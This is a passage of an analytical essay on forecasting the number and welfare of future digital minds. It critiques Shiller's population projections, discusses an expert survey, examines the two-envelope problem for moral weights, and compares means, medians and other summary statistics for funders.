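| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 9.0 | 91 billion |

A lognormal with the same ratio of mean to median would be about 4 orders of magnitude wide in 2030 and 3 in 2050, so the choice of headline number matters a lot. Shiller's abstract suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, which is below his median for that year. His mean for 2050 is more than twelve times the top of that range.

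The spread in the table comes from uncertainty about which products companies will launch, how many people will buy them, and how many of those products will be enough like a person to count. None of it comes from doubt about sentience, because his definition doesn't require sentience. A system also doesn't need all five of his traits. One with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy counts even without access to an external world, and so does an unintelligent one that has a coherent personality and learns from its surroundings.

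### How the consumer model works

Shiller treats digital minds as products and runs a Monte Carlo simulation for each kind. He illustrates the inputs with robot pets.

| Input | Robot pets |
|---|---|
| Launch of a viable product | 50% chance of a launch around 2028–2032, 50% chance of none |
| Potential buyers | 5–25% of the world's pet owners, growing by about 4% a year |
| Share of potential buyers who adopt at launch | 0.25–2% |
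| Yearly growth in adoption | −10% to 150% |
| Highest share that ever adopts | 10–30% |
| Pets per buyer | 1 (80% chance) or 2 (20% chance) |
| Fraction that count as minds | All |

In each run, the model multiplies the number of potential buyers by the share who have adopted, the number of pets per buyer and the fraction of those pets that count as minds. The growth rate of adoption has the most influence in the early years because it compounds. At 70% a year, the middle of its range, adoption rises from 0.7% to 20% in a little over six years, while at −10% it never reaches 20%.

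The limit on adoption keeps the upper tail short. If 25% of pet owners are potential buyers and 30% of those adopt, 7.5% of pet owners have a robot pet. The total can rise much further only if the number of potential buyers grows. The largest remaining uncertainty is whether anyone launches a viable product.

The robot-pet inputs don't quite match the published results. If there is a 50% chance that no viable product ever appears, about half of the runs give zero in every year, so the median should stay at or near zero. Shiller's published median for robot pets in 2050 is 104 million, so he must have used a lower chance of no launch for that projection.

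### Why the ratio falls after 2030

Most of these products will have barely started by 2030, if they exist at all. The median number of robot pets is zero in 2030 and 2035, then rises to 5.6 million in 2040 and 104 million in 2050. The mean is above zero from the start because in some runs the launch comes early and sales are already growing. As launch dates pass in more of the runs, the ratio of mean to median falls, from 10 in 2040 to 2.5 in 2050 for robot pets and from 93 in 2030 to 6.5 in 2050 for virtual friends.

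The biggest change comes from a set of figures that appears twice in the report, once for virtual guides, such as tutors and therapists, and once for virtual assistants. At least one appearance must be a copying error, because the two medians for 2050 add up to 1.62 billion, more than the 1.34 billion for all sixteen kinds together. The median for whichever product the figures describe jumps from 2.95 million in 2030 to 204 million in 2035, while the mean rises only from 60 million to 388 million. The jump in this median accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in the total median over those five years.

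After 2035 the overall ratio hardly changes, because the medians for some kinds stay far below their means. Virtual employees have a median of zero in every year through 2050, when their mean is 1.26 billion. For virtual researchers in 2050, the median is 372,000 and the mean is 862 million. These two kinds contribute about 18% of the total mean for 2050 and 0.03% of the total median. Shiller expects companies to use AI for this work, but he thinks there is a significant chance that the systems doing it won't be enough like a person to count as minds. The distributions for both kinds therefore have a spike at zero, as in the worked example.

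### Adding up medians

The total in the mean column of Shiller's table is correct no matter how the sixteen kinds are related, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Shiller gets his total median by adding the sixteen medians, and his upper figure by adding the sixteen 97.5th percentiles, but these sums generally aren't the median and 97.5th percentile of the total.

If ten kinds of digital mind each have an independent 10% chance of reaching 1 billion and otherwise never appear, their total has a median of 1 billion, the same as its mean, and a 97.5th percentile of 3 billion. The median is above zero because there is a 65% chance that at least one kind appears. Each kind alone has a median of zero and a 97.5th percentile of 1 billion, so adding these percentiles across kinds would wrongly give the total a median of zero and a 97.5th percentile of 10 billion.

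Adding percentiles gives the right answer if the numbers of all the kinds rise and fall together, so that a future with unusually many virtual friends also has unusually many of everything else. Shiller notes that social acceptance of some products may encourage the development of others, which would make the numbers rise together, but also that one popular product may take customers from another. Unless the numbers do rise and fall together, the table's median is probably too low and its 97.5th percentile too high, and the true ratios of mean to median would be smaller than 55 and 9.

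An analyst could fix this by adding up the sixteen counts within each simulated future and taking the median of those totals. That would require modelling how the kinds affect one another.

### Which minds matter most

The choice between mean and median also changes which kinds of digital minds look most important. The table applies Shiller's weights for running time and mindedness to five of these kinds in 2050.

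| Kind | Weight per system | Median number | Mean number | Weighted total at median | Weighted total at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pets | 950 | 104 million | 262 million | 99 billion | 250 billion |
| Virtual friends | 270 | 170 million | 1.1 billion | 46 billion | 300 billion |
| Robot assistants | 320 | 37 million | 113 million | 12 billion | 36 billion |
| Virtual researchers | 31,500 | 372,000 | 862 million | 12 billion | 27 trillion |
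| Virtual employees | 3,150 | 0 | 1.3 billion | 0 | 4 trillion |

Robot pets and virtual friends make up most of the weighted total at the median, but virtual researchers alone make up 86% of it at the mean, because each one runs without a break at ten times human speed. Shiller reports the same pattern across all sixteen kinds. At the mean, he also includes "simulants", characters that live continuously in simulated worlds. Each simulant has about eight times the weight of a robot pet.

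A funder who relied on the medians would study how people treat companion products, while one who relied on the means would study the systems companies use for research and office work.

Weighting also widens the gap. For these five kinds together, the mean number of systems is 12 times the median, but the mean weighted total is about 190 times the median. The futures with the most systems are also those in which many systems run all day, so the number of instances and their average running time are positively correlated. Both ratios are probably too high because they use summed medians, but the increase from 12 to about 190 comes from the difference in running time.

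The ranking at the mean depends heavily on how much an analyst trusts the mindedness score. Shiller points out that the systems with the greatest economic potential may have the weakest claims to be minds. Their score of 0.36 is less than half that of a robot pet, but this hardly offsets their much longer hours. If researchers and employees mattered a hundred times less than the score implies, the researchers' weighted total at the mean would be about 270 billion, close to the totals for virtual friends and robot pets.

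### From numbers to welfare

Shiller deliberately does not estimate total welfare, because that would require predicting what future systems are made of and whether they have experiences. His figures can still stand in for one factor in such an estimate.

Suppose the number of instances in the worked example instead follows a lognormal with his median and mean for 2050, which is 3 orders of magnitude wide. Subjective years per instance and welfare per subjective year keep their widths of 2 and 4, so the width of the product is √(9 + 4 + 16), or about 5.4 orders of magnitude. If the systems are sentient, the median total is 13 million human-equivalent years per calendar year and the mean is about 16 billion.

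The ninefold gap between mean and median in the number of systems grows to about 1,200-fold when the factors are multiplied, mostly because of welfare per subjective year. This calculation treats the factors as independent. If the number of systems and their running time are positively correlated, as Shiller's projections imply, the gap is wider. With a 10% chance of sentience, the mean falls to 1.6 billion.

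### Counting minds from computing power

Shiller's second method works out how many minds the world's supply of computing power could run at once. For 2050, he considers these ranges:

- Total computing power runs from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 operations a second, across five scenarios for chip production and efficiency.
- The share for digital minds runs from 0.001% to 10%.
- One mind needs between 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second, based on a small language model (Llama-2 7B), and 10^15, based on a human brain.

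The results run from about 1,000 minds to 2.2 × 10^14, a range of more than 11 orders of magnitude. Shiller doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations, so the grid has no mean or median of its own. An analyst who gave equal weight to the 50 combinations for these two benchmarks would get a median of about 570 million minds and a mean of 5.6 trillion, nearly 10,000 times as high. One combination accounts for 79% of that mean. It combines the most optimistic chip scenario with a 10% share and minds that need as little compute as the small language model.

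Shiller considers shares between 0.001% and 0.1% the most plausible. Restricting the grid to those shares lowers the median tenfold, to 57 million, and the mean 60-fold, to 94 billion.

The inputs for chip capacity are rough. Shiller starts from Nvidia's sales of 3.5 million Blackwell chips and assumes that these are 60% of the world's output of AI chips. That implies 5.8 million chips a year, which he rounds down to 5 million. His starting capacity for 2025 is 1.3 × 10^22 operations a second, or 2.6 × 10^15 per chip. According to his table of chip speeds, the B200, one of the Blackwell models, can perform seven times as many operations at the lowest precision listed, though each of those operations is less useful. The starting figure also leaves out chips from earlier years, and the lowest scenario assumes that companies never increase production or improve their chips, which Shiller calls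 extremely conservative.

One of the benchmarks for a single mind also appears to contain an error. Shiller estimates that a language model uses two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, it processes. For a model with 405 billion parameters processing 100 tokens a second, this gives 8 × 10^13 operations a second, but he lists 8 × 10^14. With the corrected figure, the same chips could run ten times as many minds of that size. The error doesn't affect the ends of the grid, which use other benchmarks.

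Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds. In his moderate scenario, a 0.1% share of computing power could support hundreds of billions of minds by 2050 if most of them were inactive most of the time. Demand from people and companies is therefore likely to matter more than how many minds the chips could run.

### What medians hide in the expert survey

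Caviola and Saad asked about welfare more directly in a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that work on digital minds, and warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider the subject important.

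The bias may be small, at least on timing. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that someone will have created a digital mind by 2050. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the US public when AI systems might develop subjective experience. In both groups, the median date for a 50% chance was also 2050.

Most of the welfare questions had respondents assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. One of these questions was how many years it would then take for digital minds' collective welfare capacity (how much welfare they could have, good or bad) to match that of 1,000, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. The median answers suggest that it could match that of a billion humans within five years.

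That median is compatible with very different means. If 60 respondents expected the capacity of a billion humans after five years and the other seven expected the capacity of a trillion, the median would be a billion but the mean would be 105 billion. The survey's welfare threshold also excludes any very large populations of simple minds from the totals.

Combining medians from different questions causes another problem. The median probability that someone will have created a digital mind by 2040 was 40%, so an analyst might multiply it by the median capacity estimate of a billion humans and report an expected capacity of 400 million. But people who think digital minds are likely may also expect their numbers to grow quickly. Suppose half of the respondents give a 70% chance and expect the capacity of 1.9 billion humans, while the other half give a 10% chance and expect 100 million. The averages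 are still 40% and a billion, but the average of the respondents' expected values is 670 million.

The effect is strongest for super-beneficiaries, which have more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Most respondents were doubtful, but some thought these minds could be important. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 paper by Shulman and Bostrom, compares them to Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", which gain far more from others' sacrifices than those others lose. If an analyst gives a 95% chance that digital minds average one human's capacity and a 5% chance that they average 1,000 humans', the mean is about 51, and 98% of that comes from the unlikely case.

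The respondents reached no consensus on whether digital minds' lives will go well, but leaned slightly towards a positive total. The mean could still be negative. If 40 respondents expected a total of plus 1 billion human-equivalent years and 27 expected minus 2 billion, most would be optimists but the average would be about minus 210 million. Such differences in size are worth taking seriously because, although most respondents expected only a small share of welfare to occur before companies deploy the systems, some thought that intense suffering during training could outweigh all other good and bad experiences.

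### Populations in the very long run

Estimates of long-run populations are even more sensitive to unlikely digital scenarios. *digital minds are most of what matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that future civilisations will probably have far more energy than people use today, and that it is much easier to turn resources in space into computers than into habitats for living organisms. Large biological populations would need stable habitats, probably on terraformed planets, whereas digital minds could run directly on the energy and materials in space.

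One way to estimate such a population is to divide the total computation available by the computation one mind needs, an approach that Shiller traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The same method works with power. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a civilisation that captured a millionth of its output could run about 3.8 × 10^18 minds at once if each needed 100 watts.

The table assumes that this civilisation is the only alternative to a future with 10 billion biological people.

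| Credence in the digital future | Median population | Mean population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 14 billion |
| 1 in a million | 10 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 10 billion | 3.8 × 10^16 |

The digital future contributes more to the mean than the biological one unless its probability is below about one in 380 million. Raising the captured share of sunlight from a millionth to a thousandth would multiply the digital future's contribution by 1,000 but leave the median at 10 billion.

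For the true probability to be that low, most of the doubt would have to come from steps such as whether civilisation survives, expands into space and chooses to create digital minds there in such numbers, since Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle.

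## Why the mean depends on the unit of comparison

All the welfare totals so far are in human-equivalent years, but an analyst could also measure human welfare in digital units. Changing the unit can change the mean by a factor of thousands, because welfare per subjective year (w) is a ratio between two kinds of life, and averaging the inverse of an uncertain ratio gives a different result from inverting its average.

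Suppose a year of a digital mind's life is equally likely to matter 0.01 times or 100 times as much as a year of a human's life.

| Case | Digital year, in human years | Human year, in digital years |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds matter less (50%) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Digital minds matter more (50%) | 100 | 0.01 |
| Mean | about 50 | about 50 |

One digital mind is worth about 50 humans when welfare is measured in human units, but one human is worth about 50 digital minds when it is measured in digital units. A funder who can protect a year of life for either a human or a digital mind would therefore choose the digital mind when using human units and the human when using digital units, even though the funder's credences are the same.

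In human units, a human year is worth 1 in both cases, so the large number appears in the case where digital minds matter more. Switching to digital units fixes the value of a digital year at 1 instead, which moves the large number to the case where humans matter more.

### The gap in the worked example

In the worked example, w, the value of a digital year in human years, has a median of 0.1, a width of 4 orders of magnitude and a mean of about 5. Its inverse, the value of a human year in digital years, is also lognormal with the same width, but has a median of 10 and a mean of about 500. If a human year is worth 500 digital years, a digital year is worth 0.002 human years, about 2,500 times less than the mean of 5 human years.

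For a lognormal with median m, the mean in human units is m × exp(sigma²/2), while fixing the digital unit implies m × exp(−sigma²/2). Dividing one by the other gives

**gap between the two units = exp(sigma²)**

The gap is 1.6-fold at a width of 1, sevenfold at a width of 2, and about 46 million-fold at a width of 6.

The totals change by the same factor as w. The mean total is 6.8 billion human-equivalent years with the human unit fixed, but 2.7 million with the digital unit fixed.

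The median gives the same exchange rate in either unit, 0.1 human years per digital year or 10 digital years per human year. Taking inverses reverses the order of the possible values, but the middle value stays in the middle.

The highest values of w dominate the mean in human units, and the lowest dominate it in digital units, so excluding either end narrows the gap between the two results. Caviola and Saad excluded the low end from their survey because people disagree about how to treat large populations of simple minds. In the worked example, excluding every value of w below 1 would give a mean of about 24 in human units, while averaging in digital units would imply about 2.8. The gap would shrink from 2,500-fold to about ninefold, but the estimate would no longer cover simple minds.

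### The two-envelope problem

The reversal resembles the two-envelope puzzle, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. A player picks one and reasons that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. That averages 1.25 times as much, so switching seems better. After switching, the player can use the same reasoning to justify switching back.

Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a moral version of the problem, in which someone can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain. They give equal credence to counting every individual equally and to weighting individuals by brain size, and they assume that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (Tomasik notes that this neuron count is outdated but keeps it for simplicity.) If the human's moral weight is the unit, the two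 elephants together count for either 2 or 0.5, which averages to 1.25. The human's weight also averages 1.25 when the two elephants are the unit.

Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose a funder cares only about pleasure, has a settled way to measure it, and knows that a human year contains 1 unit. A digital year contains either 0.01 or 100 units, with equal probability. Choosing the human year over the digital year would gain 0.99 units in the first case and lose 99 in the second, so the funder should protect the digital year. Calculating in digital years gives the wrong answer because the gain becomes 99 digital years and the loss 0.99, although a digital year is worth 10,000 times as much in the second case as in the first.

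If the funder instead knew how much pleasure a digital year contained but was unsure how much a human year contained, the digital year would be the right unit. If the funder were unsure about both, it would need to estimate the mean of each on the same scale of pleasure and then divide one mean by the other.

Moral uncertainty removes that common scale. In Tomasik's example, the human is worth 1 and the two elephants ½ on one moral view, and 1 and 2 on the other. Averaging the views favours the elephants, by 1.25 to 1. Multiplying all of the first view's values by 1,000 doesn't change which option is better on that view, but it changes the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik sees no correct scaling factor, so he advises against averaging moral weights across moral views.

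### Separating facts from values

The intensity factor for digital minds involves both factual and moral uncertainty. Whether a system has feelings, and how strong they are compared with human feelings, are factual questions, even if nobody knows how to answer them. Whether desires matter without feelings is a moral question. It could affect many systems because, as Shiller points out, digital minds might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences.

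An analyst can average over the facts within each moral view and report each view's average separately. Suppose factual and moral uncertainty each account for half of the squared width of w. Averaging over the facts in human units then raises the middle moral view's value for a digital year from 0.1 to about 0.7 human years. The 90% interval across moral views runs from about 0.03 to 18 human years.

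The unit then matters only if the analyst averages across the views. The average is 5 in human units and 0.1 in digital units, so the gap is 50-fold instead of 2,500-fold. How much of the original gap remains depends on how much of the uncertainty is moral, which is disputed. Tomasik treats the choice between counting individuals equally and weighting them by brain size as moral, while others see much of it as a factual question about how brains produce feelings.

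### Fixing the human unit

Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defends human units for comparisons with animals, aliens and artificial systems. The argument runs as follows:

1. People value their own experiences directly, without knowing what produces them. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not make pain seem any less bad.
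2. People understand the suffering of other beings only by comparison with their own.
3. Uncertainty about another being's welfare is therefore mostly uncertainty about how far it has something like human experience. That is a factual question, so the human value can stay fixed while the other being's value varies.

The possibility of zero welfare is another reason not to use digital units. In the worked example, there is a 90% chance that the systems are not sentient, in which case a human year would be worth infinitely many digital years. That possibility alone makes the mean in digital units infinite, whatever the analyst believes about sentient systems. St. Jules acknowledges that the mean in human units could in principle also be infinite, if there were some chance that human welfare didn't matter. But far more people doubt that a chatbot feels pain than doubt that their own pain matters.

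A reader who replied to St. Jules objected that experiencing pain does not reveal how much of it there is on a scale shared by different theories. Suppose two theories agree on the smallest system that can feel anything, but welfare grows in proportion to the number of neurons under the first and with the square of that number under the second. If a human brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as that smallest system, human welfare is 1,000 times the minimum under the first theory and a million times the minimum under the second.

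A simple digital mind ten times the minimum size has 0.01 times a human's welfare under the first theory and 0.0001 times under the second. With equal credence in both theories, its mean value is about 0.00505 in human units. If the analyst instead fixes the value of the smallest sentient system, the digital mind's mean value is 55 and the human's is 500,500, a ratio of about 0.00011. The digital mind thus counts for about 46 times as much relative to a human when the human is the unit as when the smallest system is. St. Jules replies that both theories are attempts to explain the same human experiences, so the value of those experiences should be the same under both.

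The human unit doesn't have to be perfectly constant to give the right ranking. In the opening example, let r be the value of a human year in the case where digital minds matter less, divided by its value in the case where they matter more. The mean value of a digital year divided by the mean value of a human year is

**(100 + 0.01r) / (1 + r)**

Measuring in human units amounts to assuming that r is 1, which makes the mean value of a digital year 50 times that of a human year. Measuring in digital units amounts to assuming that r is 10,000, which makes it 0.02 times that of a human year. The two means are equal when r is 100, so the digital year has the higher mean value unless a human year is worth at least 100 times as much in one case as in the other.

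### Which human experience to use as the unit

St. Jules also accepts that there is more than one possible human unit. People are unsure how to compare a pleasure with a satisfied desire, or even one pain with another. Each comparison creates its own two-envelope problem, and an analyst can fix only one of the values.

The choice of unit matters for digital minds with desires but no feelings. Suppose such a mind has ten times as much at stake in its desires as a human does, and a human's desires have an even chance of mattering a tenth as much or ten times as much as the human's feelings. If the analyst fixes the value of human feelings at 1, the human's desires have a mean value of 5.05. The human's total is then 6.05 and the digital mind's is 50.5, so the digital mind matters about 8 times as much. If the analyst instead fixes the value of human desires at 1, the human's total is again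 6.05, but the digital mind's is 10, or about 1.7 times the human's. The ratio therefore differs fivefold depending on which human value the analyst fixes.

St. Jules recommends doing the calculation separately for each human reference point, then combining the results with a method that doesn't require a common scale. He is less confident that the argument works when theories disagree about what gives experience its value. Some philosophers hold that consciousness has a special felt quality, while illusionists hold that introspection only makes it seem to have one. A moral view that values this quality itself may share no fixed point with one that values whatever creates the appearance of it.

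Another objection concerns beings who would use their own experiences as the unit. St. Jules discusses aliens, but the problem also applies to digital minds that can reason about ethics. In the worked example, a human analyst values a digital year at 5 human years, while a digital analyst with the same credences values a human year at 500 digital years. Suppose each can protect either one year for its own kind or half a year for the other kind. Both choose to help the other, so together they protect half a human year and half a digital year. If each had helped its own kind, they would have protected a full year of each.

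A commenter on the essay argued that this kind of predictable loss signals a mistake. In the money puzzle, a player who finds $100 in one envelope shouldn't assume that $50 and $200 are equally likely in the other, because their chances depend on how likely each pair of amounts was to begin with. Similarly, people should ask how much welfare they would have expected before knowing what kind of being they were. St. Jules replies that nobody has a non-arbitrary scale for that earlier expectation, and that humans and aliens have different evidence because neither can feel what the other feels. He suggests that humans and aliens could trade to avoid the loss. But people deciding today about future digital minds have no trading partner yet.

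### Normalising across moral theories

An analyst can also rescale each moral view so that all of them have similar amounts at stake, instead of choosing a human or digital unit. The zero-one rule, which Tomasik considers and rejects as a general solution, assigns 0 to each view's worst outcome and 1 to its best. In the elephant example, sparing the two elephants achieves two thirds of the possible improvement if individuals count equally and one third if brain size matters. Sparing the human achieves one third and two thirds, respectively. Both choices average one half across the two views, so they rank equally under the rule.

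For digital minds, the result depends on population size. The table applies the rule to two equally likely moral views, under which a digital year is worth 0.01 and 100 human years respectively. Each view's scale runs from protecting nobody to protecting everyone.

| Digital years for each human year in the population | Value of protecting one digital year, in human years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 |
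| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.12 |

A hundredfold increase in the digital population makes each digital year matter about 70 times less, even though the digital minds themselves are unchanged. When they are numerous, the total at stake is enormous on the view that values them highly, so protecting one more year achieves only a tiny fraction of that view's best outcome. A welfare estimate that multiplies the number of instances by w assumes that w doesn't depend on that number, so it cannot use these weights without changing its basic structure.

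Tomasik gives a similar example of someone unsure whether to care only about their own welfare or about the welfare of all animals. The rule probably favours selfishness, because improving one life by a given fraction is easier than improving every animal's life by the same fraction. The rule also fails for moral views with no best or worst outcome. Variance voting equalises the variance, rather than the range, of the values each view assigns to the options (St. Jules cites *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). This avoids relying only on the two extremes, but the weights still depend on which options the analyst includes.

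### Leaving the choice open

Tomasik prefers to think of competing moral views as factions in a parliament that bargain over resources. If one faction values a chicken at two thirds of a human and another at one tenth, he would give each faction part of the budget and let them trade, rather than use the average of 0.38. A funder who gave equal credence to valuing a digital year at 0.01 and at 100 human years could likewise divide the money between human and digital projects without calculating a mean.

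The drawback of a parliament is that it gives no single figure for how much welfare is at stake, and the split depends on each faction's bargaining power. St. Jules also suggests a parliament for choosing between human reference points, so he and Tomasik differ mainly over how much uncertainty an analyst can average over before using one.

An analyst who wants a compromise between the two answers in the worked example, 5 and 0.002, could take their geometric mean, which is 0.1, the same as the median. Fixing a unit halfway between human and digital welfare on the log scale also gives 0.1. In the comments on his essay, St. Jules says that averaging moral weights geometrically is unprincipled because it does not maximise expected value. Using the geometric mean also means handling the possibility that the systems have no welfare separately.

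There may also be no exact ratio. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* argues that comparisons are most precise between beings whose welfare works in similar ways, and that reasonable bounds widen or disappear as the beings become more different. Two functionally identical brains can be compared state by state, so on this view an accurate simulation of a human brain would have a w close to 1, but a system built around a language model might have no definite w. In that case, more research could not narrow the interval to a single value, and an analyst who draws w from a lognormal would be wrongly assuming that w has a precise but unknown value.

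## What each summary statistic answers

After choosing a unit and a distribution, an analyst still has to decide which summary statistic to give a funder. The table compares the usual options for the worked example. The figures are in human-equivalent years and include the 10% chance of sentience. The last column applies the earlier ceiling of 100 billion.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Value | Value with the ceiling |
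|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | What is the average of all possible totals, weighted by probability? | 680 million | 80 million |
| Median | Where is the midpoint of the possible totals? | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | What is the average order of magnitude? | 0 | 0 |
| Capped mean | What is the average if no total counts for more than the 99th percentile? | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| 95th percentile | Which figure does the total have a 5% chance of exceeding? | 1 million | 1 million |
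| 99th percentile | Which figure does the total have a 1% chance of exceeding? | 220 million | 220 million |
| Chance of exceeding a threshold | How likely is the total to be above 10 million? | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The ceiling changes only the mean, because no other figure in the table depends on how large the very largest totals are. Anyone who counts every human-equivalent year equally needs to know how large those totals are. But the mean is a poor forecast, since the true total has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 680 million.

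The median would still be zero if the total for sentient systems were a thousand times larger. The total has a 5% chance of exceeding 1 million, but a funder who hears that the median is zero might conclude that nothing is at stake.

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the totals, converted back to an ordinary number. For sentient systems it is 1 million, the same as the median, but any chance of a zero total makes it zero. Adding 1 to every total before taking logarithms and subtracting it at the end avoids this and gives about 3 human-equivalent years. Adding and subtracting 1,000 instead gives about 1,000. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, advise against this fix for health costs, where many patients cost nothing, partly because the choice of constant is arbitrary. Even without zeros,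 the geometric mean treats a fall from 10 billion to 1 billion human-equivalent years as no worse than a fall from 10 to 1.

A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme totals, while a capped mean lowers them to a set limit. Leaving out the top 1% of totals gives a mean of 1.2 million, and capping them at the 99th percentile gives 3.4 million. A cap at the 99.9th percentile gives 38 million, and one at the 99.99th gives 134 million, so the result depends mostly on the cutoff.

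Capping makes sense when an extreme value may be a mistake. *Annual Direct Cost and Cost-Drivers of Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* replaced one extreme patient-reported number of outpatient visits with the 99th percentile to avoid inflating the total cost. In a digital welfare estimate, however, the largest totals follow from the analyst's distributions. An analyst who doesn't believe those totals should change the distributions or justify a ceiling.

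Percentiles are useful for planning questions, such as how large a total a plan must handle to be sufficient in 95% of cases. A percentile doesn't show how good or bad the outcomes beyond it are. The 99th percentile is 220 million, but the top 1% of outcomes average about 67 billion, roughly 310 times as much.

The chance of exceeding a threshold is useful if something changes at that threshold. Health economists use cost-effectiveness acceptability curves, which plot the probability that a treatment is good value against the price a health service would pay for the benefit. *A guide to cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick and Byford, 2005) describes a trial of cognitive-behavioural therapy in which 693 of 1,000 resamples of the data showed a cost saving. The therapy therefore had a 69% chance of being cost-effective even if the health service would pay nothing for the improvement,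 and a 90% chance if it would pay £655 per point on a scale of functioning. Fenwick and Byford warn that such probabilities should not, in general, be used to decide whether to adopt a treatment.

*Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues, 2007) argues that the curve can look the same for very different distributions of cost and effect. Similarly, in the worked example, multiplying every total above 10 million by 1,000 would raise the mean almost 1,000-fold but leave the chance of exceeding 10 million at 2.9%.

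### Which error each number minimises

Statisticians often justify a summary statistic by the kind of error it minimises. Suppose the analyst reports x and the true total is Y. The average squared error is

**average of (x − Y)² = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)²**

The analyst controls only the second term, which is zero when x is the mean. Squaring makes one error of 1 billion as bad as a million errors of 1 million, so rare, very large totals greatly raise the best value to report.

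The median minimises the average absolute error, |x − Y|, where x is the reported value and Y is the total. Raising x by one unit adds 1 to the error when the total is at or below x, and can subtract at most 1 when the total is above x. Raising x therefore reduces the average error only if the total has more than a 50% chance of being above x. In the worked example, raising x from 0 to 1 increases the error 90% of the time, so the best value to report is 0.

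Other percentiles minimise a weighted absolute error, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains. If underestimating the total is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best report is the 95th percentile, 1 million. The best report would be 680 million only if underestimating were about 165 times as bad.

A capped mean also has a matching error measure, the Huber loss, which squares errors up to a cutoff and grows only linearly beyond it. With a cutoff of 10 million, the best report is about 390,000, which is the mean after capping every total at 10 million above the report itself. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that a very large cutoff gives the ordinary mean and a very small one gives the median.

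The choice of error measure can matter even more than these examples suggest. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) derives the best report for several common measures. The table applies his results to the worked example, assuming the systems are sentient.

| Error to minimise | Best report | Value, in human-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error as a share of the true total | median / exp(sigma²) | 0.02 |
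| Absolute error | median | 1 million |
| Squared error | median × exp(sigma²/2) | 6.8 billion |
| Absolute error as a share of the reported total | median × exp(sigma²) | 46 trillion |

All four numbers come from the same credence distribution. Dividing the error by the true total penalizes errors heavily when that total is tiny, so the best report is tiny too. Dividing the error by the reported total penalizes overestimates lightly, because their error can never exceed 100%. The best report is then 46 trillion, and totals above that level supply half of the mean.

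Gneiting also shows how a careless choice of error measure can reward bad forecasters. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew how the values arose forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist won on absolute error, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won when error was measured as a share of the forecast. Had the statistician known that absolute error would be used, she could have forecast the median and scored 0.86.

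Surveys of experts should ask for a named statistic. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that people asked for a "best prediction" may give a mean, a median or something else. In the worked example, two experts with identical credences could answer 680 million and 0 if they reported different statistics.

A funder's loss from spending money badly is different from all of these errors. If reports of 600 million and 700 million lead to the same grant, the funder loses nothing by receiving one rather than the other. Gneiting describes a more general approach in which the decision-maker lists the possible actions, assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Reporting a number is only one kind of action. A funder choosing between programmes should start with the welfare at stake in that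 choice, which determines the right statistic.

### Only means add up

A funder can add the means for several programmes to get the mean of their total, as with Shiller's sixteen kinds of digital mind. This generally doesn't work for medians, percentiles or threshold probabilities, which a funder can't combine without knowing how the programmes are related.

Health economists rely on the mean because multiplying it by the number of patients gives the total cost. Mihaylova and colleagues report wide agreement that policy makers need the mean, even though costs are strongly skewed, with many zeros and a heavy tail. Suppose 90 of a hospital's 100 patients cost £1,000 each and the other 10 cost £50,000 each. Multiplying the median by 100 gives a budget of £100,000, but the bill is £590,000. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs of medical management of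 ectopic pregnancy compared to surgery?* includes means in its results because only the mean connects the cost of one patient to the overall budget. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability* recommends reporting both the mean and the median, because the median is more informative about an individual patient.

A hospital treats many patients, so what it pays per patient will be close to the average. Whether a funder of digital welfare projects will also get a result close to the average depends on how the projects are related.

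Suppose a funder can support 1,000 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of protecting 1 million human-equivalent years and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The median benefit of each project is zero, but the total benefit has a mean of 100 million years and a 90% interval from about 84 million to 116 million. The chance that the total falls below 50 million is less than one in 10 million. A funder who rejected each project because of its median would almost certainly give up a large benefit.

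Now suppose that all 1,000 projects can succeed only if digital sentience is possible, which has a probability of 20%. If it is, each project independently has a 50% chance of success. Each project still has a 10% chance of success overall, and the mean total is still 100 million. But there is an 80% chance that every project fails and a 20% chance that the total is close to 500 million, so the median total is zero. Adding more projects would increase the possible gain without reducing the 80% chance of achieving nothing.

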